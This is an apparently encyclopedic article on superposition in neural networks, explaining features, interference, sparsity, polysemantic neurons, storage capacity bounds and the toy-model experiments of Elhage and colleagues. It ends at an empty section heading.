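# Representational and Computational Superposition in Neural Networks

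## Features, neurons, sparsity and interference

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. In representational superposition, a layer stores features that earlier layers computed. In computational superposition, a layer computes more new features than it has neurons. Both ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what a trained network does from its weights and activations. Researchers understand representational superposition fairly well, but they still disagree about what counts as computational superposition.

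### Layers and neurons

A network turns its input, such as an image or text, into a list of numbers and transforms the list in stages called layers. The list at a given layer is the activation vector, h. If h contains d numbers, the layer has d dimensions, and h is a point in d-dimensional space.

A neuron produces one of these numbers. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In most theoretical work on superposition, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Large language models mostly use smoother functions of a similar shape. Some nonlinearity is necessary because a series of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

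The nonlinearity also gives individual coordinates a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a layer has no ReLU, one can apply an invertible linear map to its activations and the inverse map to the weights that follow without changing the network's behavior. This changes what every coordinate represents, so there is no reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful. A ReLU prevents this change of coordinates because it acts on each coordinate separately. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that come straight out of a nonlinearity. The coordinates of a language model's residual stream, the running total that its layers read from and add to, are not neurons in this sense.

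### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that has a value. For example, "contains a wheel" might have the value 1 for one photograph and 0 for another. Researchers haven't settled on a more specific definition. Gurnee and colleagues require a feature to be a property that most people would recognize, while Elhage and colleagues lean toward counting any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The second definition could include features that no human has a word for.

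The working assumption is that each feature has a direction, a fixed vector that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. Let m be the number of features, f₁ to fₘ their values and w₁ to wₘ their directions. Then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

Inactive features have value 0, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its value. Notation varies between papers, and several use m for the number of dimensions and d for the number of features. The formula is an idealization. Many concepts in trained networks seem to follow it, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, including concepts that take up several dimensions and quantities that vary along a curve.

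A later layer that uses a feature's value must recover it from h, and the rule for doing so is called a readout. The simplest readout is a dot product, which multiplies h and the feature's direction coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. If all directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the dot product returns every value exactly. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, so when m exceeds d, some of them must overlap.

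The smallest interesting case, which Shi and colleagues also work through, has three features in two dimensions. Place three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. Suppose only feature 2 is active, with value 1. The activation vector is then w₂, and the readout for feature 2 gives 1, which is correct. The readout for feature 1 gives −0.5, although feature 1 is inactive. This −0.5 is interference, an error in reading one feature caused by another active feature with an overlapping direction. The table gives the readings for several inputs.

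| Active features | Activation vector | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, a ReLU after the dot product recovers the correct values by turning both readings of −0.5 into 0 and leaving the 1 unchanged. When two are active, each true value of 1 comes out as 0.5. A threshold at 0.25 still gives the right answer if the features can only be 0 or 1, but if they can take any value in between, a reading of 0.5 is ambiguous, because feature 1 on its own at half strength would also produce it. When all three are active, the directions cancel, so h is the same as for an empty input, and no readout can distinguish the two cases.

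For directions of length 1 the general rule is

reading of feature i = fᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The sum is smaller when the overlaps are smaller and when fewer other features have a value above zero.

### Sparsity

Sparsity means that only a few features, at most k, are active on any one input. It is a plausible assumption about the world. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. A network may need to track an enormous number of such properties, nearly all of them absent on any given input.

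Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between a pair of features, and the distinction shows why sparsity helps so much. In alternating interference (the first row of the table), only one feature is active, and the readout must avoid reporting the other. A ReLU or a threshold handles this well. In simultaneous interference (the second row), both features are active and distort each other's readings, which is much harder to undo. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the probability that exactly one is active grows roughly in proportion to p, while the probability that both are active is p². At p = 0.1, exactly one feature is active on 18 percent of inputs and both are active on 1 percent. At p = 0.01, the figures are about 2 percent and 0.01 percent. The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks only in proportion to p, so as features become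 rarer, simultaneous interference falls much faster than the benefit.

Features that never occur together are the extreme case. The word pairs "social security" and "prime factors" cannot appear at the same position in a text, so their representations can overlap without both features being active at once. Interference is a bigger problem for graded features than for on-or-off ones, because a small true value can look the same as interference from a strongly active feature that overlaps with it.

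Even if each feature is rarely active, many can be active at once, and their small errors can add up. For example, if ten thousand features are each active 1 percent of the time, a typical input has about a hundred active features. If k features are active, no overlap exceeds μ in size, and no value exceeds 1, the interference in any one reading is at most kμ. With overlaps of 0.01, this bound is 0.05 for five active features, which is small enough to ignore, but for a hundred the interference could reach 1, as large as the signal. The ReLU also matters. Shi and colleagues note that under a purely linear readout, even one active feature causes errors on its inactive neighbors, so sparsity makes those errors less frequent but does not remove them.

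The discussion so far treats interference as noise, which is right when features occur independently. Real features are often correlated, and interference between them can then help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and then reconstruct them. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", usually bringing it closer to the correct value. The networks still needed a ReLU to suppress interference when it was misleading.

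### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Interest in superposition arose because researchers who inspected neurons one at a time kept finding polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition would explain such neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition.

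An example from Shi and colleagues shows why. Put two features on the two axes of a plane, feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each coordinate carries one feature. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation vector becomes

h = (0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂, 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂).

Both coordinates now change with both features, so each would look polysemantic if examined alone. But only the orientation of the feature directions relative to the coordinate axes has changed. The two directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and a readout along the first returns f₁ exactly, whatever the value of f₂. The two features occupy two dimensions and do not interfere.

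The example concerns coordinates before any ReLU, and Gurnee and colleagues would expect this sort of mixing in a layer without one. It is more surprising in a layer of true neurons, because features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can disturb each other there. Mixing can also occur when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights assigned several features to the same neuron and training left them there. A researcher can establish polysemanticity by studying one neuron, but proving superposition requires showing that the whole layer has more recoverable features than dimensions.

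Researchers are revising their view of how polysemantic language model neurons are. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought these neurons rarely matched a clean feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate a layer. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the inputs that activated them most, but clearly more mixed over a wider range of activation. The gap was largest in a test of 1,500 two-word phrases. In the text that most activated the best-matching unit, the transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases and the neuron in almost none. Common, broad features may well have nearly dedicated neurons while rare, specific ones share neurons, as the argument from sparsity would predict.

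### Storing a feature and producing one

Suppose a layer of an image network has d dimensions and carries more than d features, including "wheel" and "window". If the next layer can still read each of these two with a tolerable error, the first layer stores them in superposition. This storage computes nothing new, since the values read out are the values that were put in. Now suppose the next layer has to compute "car", a feature that is active when wheel and window are both present. If the inputs are 0 or 1, one dedicated neuron could do this, because ReLU(wheel + window − 1) equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. In computational superposition, "car" is instead computed jointly by several neurons that respond to wheels and windows and also to the inputs of other features. The same neurons compute m′ new features, although there are fewer than m′ neurons. Definitions differ on how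 strictly they require there to be fewer neurons than new features.

The example that gave superposition its name is about storage. In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in one layer of InceptionV1 that detected cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer had no pure car neuron and instead spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. That layer only passed along a feature that the dedicated neuron had already computed. The essay proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain polysemantic neurons, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small trained networks two years later. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to earlier studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh.

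How hard a network is to interpret depends largely on whether it only stores features in superposition or also computes in superposition. Olah and colleagues illustrate the basic difficulty: if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. If networks only store features in superposition, researchers can address this fairly directly by recovering the feature directions from the activations and then looking for the neurons that compute each feature. If networks also compute in superposition, even a perfect list of stored features would not show how the network produced them, because no neuron's weights belong to one feature alone. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) expect this harder case to be common, because a network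 under pressure to learn as many circuits as possible will probably compute them in the most compressed form it can.

Some evidence suggests that the difficulty does not affect every part of a language model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, for small groups of neurons that do a recognizable job. One group of six neurons, drawn from six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total, promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 10.3 percent of the held-out test texts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The other texts might involve computation spread over many more neurons, or the search might have missed the groups responsible.

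## Storing more features than a layer has dimensions

A layer stores features only if their values can be recovered, so overlapping directions alone are not evidence of storage. Prieto and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions, one on the geometry of the feature directions and one on the recovery of the feature values.

### An exact definition

Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₘ, so that the activation vector is h = Wf. A decoder is a readout for all the features at once. Its score on feature i is the share of that feature's variance that it explains:

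R²ᵢ = 1 − (average squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i).

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. For a chosen tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if it meets both conditions:

- Interference: the direction of each feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other.
- Recoverability: a single decoder scores at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

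The rotated pair of features in the previous section fails the interference condition because its directions are orthogonal. The recoverability condition excludes directions that overlap too much for any decoder to separate the values. Neither condition depends on the number of features, so two overlapping features in a ten-dimensional layer could meet both. Representational superposition also requires more recoverable features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this with the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions divided by d. The packing degree cannot exceed 1 in a layer with orthogonal directions.

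Whether a feature counts as recoverable from h depends on which decoders are allowed. Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder reaches the required score. Such a decoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h and adds a constant. A feature is in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders reach that score. Because the score is an average over inputs, a decoder can reach it while failing completely on rare inputs.

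### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible case, which Shi and colleagues work through, shows how much the decoder matters. Two features share a single dimension, in which feature 1 has the direction +1 and feature 2 has the direction −1:

h = f₁ − f₂.

Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A ReLU decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). The table compares its reading of feature 1 with the best linear reading when p = 0.1.

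| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU reading of feature 1 | Best linear reading of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 only | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 only | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| both | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, in which case they cancel and it reads both as absent. Its average squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so

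R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder estimates f₁ as ah + c. With a = 1, the estimate would be correct when only feature 1 was active but near −1 when only feature 2 was active. With a = 0, the estimate would not depend on h. The best compromise is the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of h and f₁ divided by the variance of h. Let v be the variance of each feature. Because the features are independent, h has variance 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v. The slope is therefore v/(2v) = ½, and the share of variance explained is v²/(v × 2v) = ½. Neither value depends on the probability p, so the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

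So for small p, the two features are in non-linear superposition. A linear probe (a linear decoder trained to detect one feature) would score poorly on a feature that this layer stores almost perfectly.

One alternative to sharing the dimension is to store feature 1 exactly and always read feature 2 as 0. This gives an expected total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If feature 2 is instead read as its average, sharing is better when p is below ⅓. Graded features also interfere when both are active. If f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 0.4, then h = 0.5, and the ReLU decoder returns 0.5 and 0, both too low by 0.4.

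The figure of one half reflects a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that when independent features have equal variance, a linear decoder's average R² cannot exceed d/m. If m is much larger than d, the features can therefore all be in linear superposition only if they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues demonstrated this with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU decoder arranged the features in the same circle that a linear network finds, so that correlated features helped to reconstruct one another. With six to ten dimensions, it used opposite pairs like the one above and relied on the ReLU. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension and used no superposition.

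### The storage toy model of 2022

When Elhage and colleagues set out to show that superposition occurs in trained networks, they built about the simplest network in which it could:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is the list of m feature values. The matrix W compresses it to d numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product of those numbers with each feature direction. The bias b shifts each dot product, and the ReLU sets negative results to 0. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between the output and x, with each feature's error weighted by the importance the researchers assigned to it. In the synthetic data, each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without the ReLU.

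Without the ReLU, the network stored the d most important features and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same on dense data but stored more features as the data became sparser. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features in orthogonal directions when the data was dense. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, each made of two features with opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

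These shapes result from the ReLU. On very sparse data, most nonzero inputs have a single active feature. If feature i is active with value 1, the reading of an inactive feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ). A negative overlap therefore causes no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. Antipodal pairs have only negative overlaps. In a pentagon, directions two places apart overlap by −0.81, which the ReLU removes, but neighbors overlap by +0.31. A slightly negative bias offsets this positive overlap but also lowers the readings of active features, so the network lengthens the directions a little to compensate.

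Changes from one arrangement to another were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored it opposite the first, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In a network that arranged five features in a pentagon, making one feature about two and a half times rarer than the others collapsed the pentagon into two antipodal pairs and left the rare feature with no direction.

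To measure how much of the layer each feature uses, they calculated what Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call its capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (sum over all features j, including i, of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²).

Capacity is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other, and the capacities of all features add up to at most d. Each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½ in an antipodal pair, ⅔ in a triangle of three directions, ¾ in a tetrahedron of four and ⅖ in a pentagon of five. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the measured values clustered at these fractions. Scherlis and colleagues note that capacity can also be interpreted as the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading, which is why the antipodal pair gives ½ both here and in the variance calculation. A ReLU can recover the features in that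 pair almost perfectly when they are rare, so capacity does not measure what a ReLU can recover.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited quantity that training divides among features. Training allocates it where it reduces the loss most, so very important features get a full dimension and unimportant ones get none. Features share dimensions only if each equal increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. In the network they analyzed, this happens when the features' kurtosis exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variance comes from rare large values, and making a feature sparser raises it.

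Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their model, and later work supports this. The network that Scherlis and colleagues studied, which has a different task, forms one large group of overlapping directions instead of many small shapes. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, correlated features form clusters and circles.

The basic finding has held up at a larger scale. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Narrow networks left some features out, even though nothing in the data distinguished them from the rest. The share of features represented grew with the width d until every feature had a direction. This happened at a critical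 width roughly proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the average number active. Beyond that width, the loss fell in proportion to 1/d.

### Room for exponentially many directions

Pentagons and tetrahedra hold a few features in two or three dimensions. Wide layers can hold far more, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which m points can be projected into a number of dimensions proportional to log m while roughly preserving pairwise distances. Projecting m orthogonal directions this way leaves them nearly orthogonal.

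*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short argument for how many directions can fit in d dimensions with little overlap. It sets each of a direction's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of two directions is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to 0. The probability that the size of this dot product, the overlap, exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of m directions must have all overlaps within μ, so such a set exists for any m up to e^(dμ²/4).

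With overlaps of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions to 8,000 squares the guaranteed number, giving about 485 million.

However, an activation vector is usually a sum of several feature directions, and a decoder can't always recover the features from the sum, even if every pair of directions is nearly orthogonal. For example, a layer might represent 100 features with orthogonal unit vectors and a 101st feature with the sum of those vectors, rescaled to length 1. The 101st vector has a dot product of only 0.1 with each of the others. But if the first 100 features are all active with value 0.1, the activation vector is the same as when only the 101st is active, with value 1, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. A limit on the number of active features would exclude the first input and remove the ambiguity.

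Feature directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal to one another, because the readout for a feature can use a different direction from the feature itself. Each readout direction needs to be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues use this to construct a code in which all the feature directions point almost the same way. They add one long vector to every feature direction and choose readout directions that are nearly orthogonal to that vector, so that it cancels out.

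### How wide the layer must be

The question is therefore how many dimensions a layer needs for a given kind of decoder to recover every feature when at most k are active. Garg and colleagues answer it for linear decoders. They look for the smallest d at which some encoder and one fixed linear map can recover all m features with error below ε. This must hold for every input with at most k active features, whose values can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

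An upper bound follows from the random directions above. Since interference is at most kμ, overlaps no larger than μ = ε/k keep it within ε. Since the required width is proportional to (log m)/μ², a width of order

k² log m / ε²

is enough. For fixed k and ε, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but doubling the number of active features quadruples the width.

A better encoder could not reduce the width much further. Garg and colleagues prove that, for fixed ε, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Their proof considers the m × m table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has rank at most d because all the information passes through d dimensions, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table of low rank cannot have small entries everywhere off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues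 apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of features and find that, if d is too small, each such subset contains an interfering pair. With so many interfering pairs, some readout must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates k features with same-sign responses produces an error above ε.

The bound still holds if each readout adds a bias and a ReLU. Suppose features are 0 or 1 and the output only has to be positive when the feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates present from absent, a threshold on the linear reading would too. Garg and colleagues prove the same nearly quadratic lower bound for thresholds. In the example with two features in one dimension, the ReLU greatly reduced the average error but still failed when both features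 were active. A worst-case guarantee for k = 2 has to cover that input.

More elaborate decoders need far less width. Compressed sensing is the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Results from 2006 by Candès, Donoho and others show that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly. The decoder chooses, from all the lists of feature values that would produce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favors lists with few nonzero entries. But it has to solve a new optimization problem for every input, whereas a neuron in the next layer applies the same weights every time. A network could approximate the solution over several layers, and transformers can implement iterative decoders of this general kind.

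The quadratic cost also comes from insisting on success for every possible combination of k features. Usually some interference is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels, and the total grows like √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise. For any one set of k active features and randomly chosen directions, without noise, a linear decoder keeps all errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the width reaches about

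(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a million features with 20 active, an error tolerance of ½ and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,100 dimensions. The random construction for the worst case would need about 88,000. A layer with 3,100 dimensions would still fail on some combinations of features, which matters if those combinations are common or an adversary can choose them.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap for the decoder of the 2022 toy model when features are 0 or 1 and the decoder only has to identify which are active. With suitable directions, it can handle every combination of up to about √d active features, but if features are active at random, it usually succeeds with up to about d/log m. One example stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of 1/7 in absolute value between every pair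 of directions. The paper's theorem guarantees recovery of any three active features and shows that no choice of bias works for every set of four, although the decoder correctly identifies six in the example plotted.

These results are compatible with the limit of d/m on the average R² of linear decoders, even though they show that a linear map can read exponentially many independent features, because R² measures squared error relative to a feature's variance. If 20 of a million features are active on average, each has a variance of about 0.00002. An error of 0.1 is small enough to tell whether a feature is 0 or 1, but its square, 0.01, is 500 times the variance. A linear decoder can thus keep every error below 0.1 and still have a very poor R².

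### What storage does not require

In all of this work, the target output is the input itself. A layer with at least m dimensions could store and return every feature without a nonlinearity by giving each its own dimension. The ReLU in the 2022 model only reduces errors caused by features sharing dimensions. The model has m ReLUs at the output, one for each feature, and only its linear middle layer has fewer than m dimensions.

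Results about storing features do not establish how well a network can compute new ones, and Shi and colleagues report a much lower ceiling for computing features than for storing them. The network that Scherlis and colleagues analyzed, for example, has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, which no linear map can do, and it has fewer squaring neurons than inputs. Elhage and colleagues used a similar task in 2022, with absolute values instead of squares. Garg and colleagues also point out a constraint on deep networks. A layer may store exponentially many features in a form that the next layer can read, but each neuron in the next layer takes only one linear reading, so that layer cannot extract them all individually.

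## The absolute-value experiments of 2022

To study how a network computes in shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the middle layer of their storage model and kept the task the same. This revealed a good deal about how features share neurons, but the task did not require the ReLU. They then changed the task to computing absolute values, which does require one.

### A hidden layer that only copies its input

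The modified network was

h = ReLU(Wx), output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Because the hidden layer now consists of true neurons, W shows directly which features each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss, because networks this small were hard to train well.

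When features were active at least half the time, each of the five neurons represented a single feature, so the network represented only five of the ten features. When features were active between about 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. One of these three activated both neurons, and the others activated one each. When features were active 4 percent of the time or less, each feature activated a different pair of neurons, which was possible because five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, repeated these experiments and reported identical findings in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper.

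Copying is a linear task, however, and the ReLU only gets in the way. A network can avoid it with a bias. If c is large enough that w · x + c never becomes negative, then

ReLU(w · x + c) = w · x + c,

and the next layer can subtract c again. Networks with hidden biases did this whenever they could. Removing the biases didn't solve the problem, because a network with many features could imitate a bias by averaging over them. The ReLU therefore mattered only in very small networks that had no way around it.

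### A task that needs the nonlinearity

In the new task, the network receives m numbers and has to output the absolute value of each. Each input xᵢ is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Negative values are essential, since the absolute value of a positive number is the number itself. The network is

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are separate matrices and the hidden layer has no bias. Training minimizes the average of

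I₁(y₁ − |x₁|)² + … + Iₘ(yₘ − |xₘ|)²,

in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

No linear function of xᵢ is any help here. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so xᵢ and |xᵢ| have zero covariance, and the best linear estimate of |xᵢ| is a constant. The ReLU at the output could rescue half the cases by returning xᵢ when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. To get both signs right, the network needs the hidden ReLUs:

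|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This circuit uses two neurons per feature, one for each sign.

Elhage and colleagues think of x and y as layers of an imagined larger network with a separate neuron for every feature. The hidden layer stands for the smaller network that researchers observe. If the small network can produce the right outputs, it is in effect a noisy simulation of the large one, and they suggest real networks may work this way too.

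With three features and six neurons, training produced the expected circuit, except that the scale of each neuron's weights was arbitrary. Because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z) for positive α, multiplying a neuron's input weights by α and dividing its output weights by α doesn't change the network's output. To make neurons comparable, *Toy Models of Superposition* rescaled each one so that its largest input weight had size 1.

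### From dedicated neurons to shared ones

The main experiment used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 exact circuits. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. Elhage and colleagues trained networks at seven levels of sparsity.

| Probability that a feature is active | Average number of active features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every neuron serves one feature |
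| 0.3 | 30 | Every neuron still serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few neurons are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A few neurons are highly polysemantic and serve unimportant features |
| 0.01 | 1 | More neurons are polysemantic |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The polysemantic neurons respond to still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All neurons are highly polysemantic |

As in the storage model, sharing becomes more common as features interfere less often. When each feature is active with probability 0.001, about 90 percent of inputs have no active features, and about 95 percent of the rest have only one.

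At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were dedicated to a single feature, usually one of the most important, and others were shared. Many of the shared neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with smaller weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would conclude that it had a single meaning, because the secondary features appear at lower activations. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, but they called the resemblance only suggestive, since a toy network can match a real one in this respect for other reasons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons and transcoders four years later also fits the pattern.

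The evidence that these networks compute with shared neurons comes from their weights, and the researchers judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was. The loss does not measure how much sharing helped. According to a footnote in the paper, sharing appears when the data becomes sparser, but this also changes the task, so the losses are not comparable.

### Asymmetric superposition and inhibition

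A neuron has only one output value, so a neuron that serves two features sends the same signal whichever of them is active. Elhage and colleagues examined how one trained network handled this. Most of its neurons belonged to ordinary absolute-value circuits, but two pairs worked differently.

In each pair, one neuron serves two features with very unequal weights. In the example they give, the input weights are 2 and −½ and the output weights are ½ and 2:

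u = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂),

with ½u going to y₁ and 2u going to y₂. The neuron handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2.

Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Then u = 2, so the neuron adds 1 to y₁, which is correct, and 4 to y₂, which should be 0. Now suppose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. Then u = ½, so the neuron adds 1 to y₂, which is correct, and ¼ to y₁, which should be 0. Feature 1 therefore interferes with feature 2 much more than feature 2 interferes with feature 1.

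Without any correction, the unequal weights would do much worse than equal ones. Equal weights (1 and −1 in, 1 and 1 out) would cause an error of 1 in each direction, for a total squared error of 2. The unequal weights give 4² + (¼)², or about 16. As long as each feature's own output is correct, the two errors multiply to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

But the large error occurs only when feature 1 is positive, which a second neuron can detect. This neuron is v = ReLU(x₁), with an illustrative output weight of −5 to y₂. When x₁ = 1 alone, y₂ receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into 0. When x₂ = −1 alone, v is 0 and y₂ keeps its correct value.

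| Active inputs | u | y₁ (target) | y₂ without inhibition | y₂ with inhibition (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (1) | 4 | 0 (0) |
| x₂ = −1 | ½ | ¼ (0) | 1 | 1 (1) |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 | 2½ | 1¼ (1) | 5 | 0 (1) |

The inhibiting neuron turns a large positive error into a harmless negative one, as antipodal pairs do in the storage model. But in the last row, where both features are active, the inhibition also erases a correct value.

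On its own, this pair of neurons saves nothing. Two dedicated neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂), would do the same work without error. The arrangement becomes worthwhile when the inhibiting neuron has another job as well. For example, two neurons can share a primary feature while each inhibits the other's secondary feature:

u = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), v = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₃),

y₁ = ReLU(¼u + ¼v), y₂ = ReLU(2u − 2v), y₃ = ReLU(2v − 2u).

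If x₁ = 1 alone, both neurons equal 2, so y₁ is 1 and the contributions to y₂ and y₃ cancel. If x₂ = −1 alone, u is ½ and v is 0. Then y₂ is 1 and y₃ is 0, and the only error is that y₁ is ⅛ instead of 0. The case of x₃ = −1 is the mirror image. The two neurons thus handle one side of the absolute value for each of three features.

Suppose the three features are equally important and each of the three sides is equally rare. Two dedicated neurons would have to ignore one side. Sharing the neurons replaces that loss with two squared errors that are each 1/64 as large, or 1/32 in total. It also adds errors when two features are active at once. For instance, if x₂ and x₃ are both −1, u and v are equal, and y₂ and y₃ are both 0. As with storage, the saving outweighs these added errors only if the features are rare enough.

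Asymmetric weights and inhibition did not account for a few of the weights in the trained network. Elhage and colleagues believe that these act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions.

### Fewer neurons for the same task

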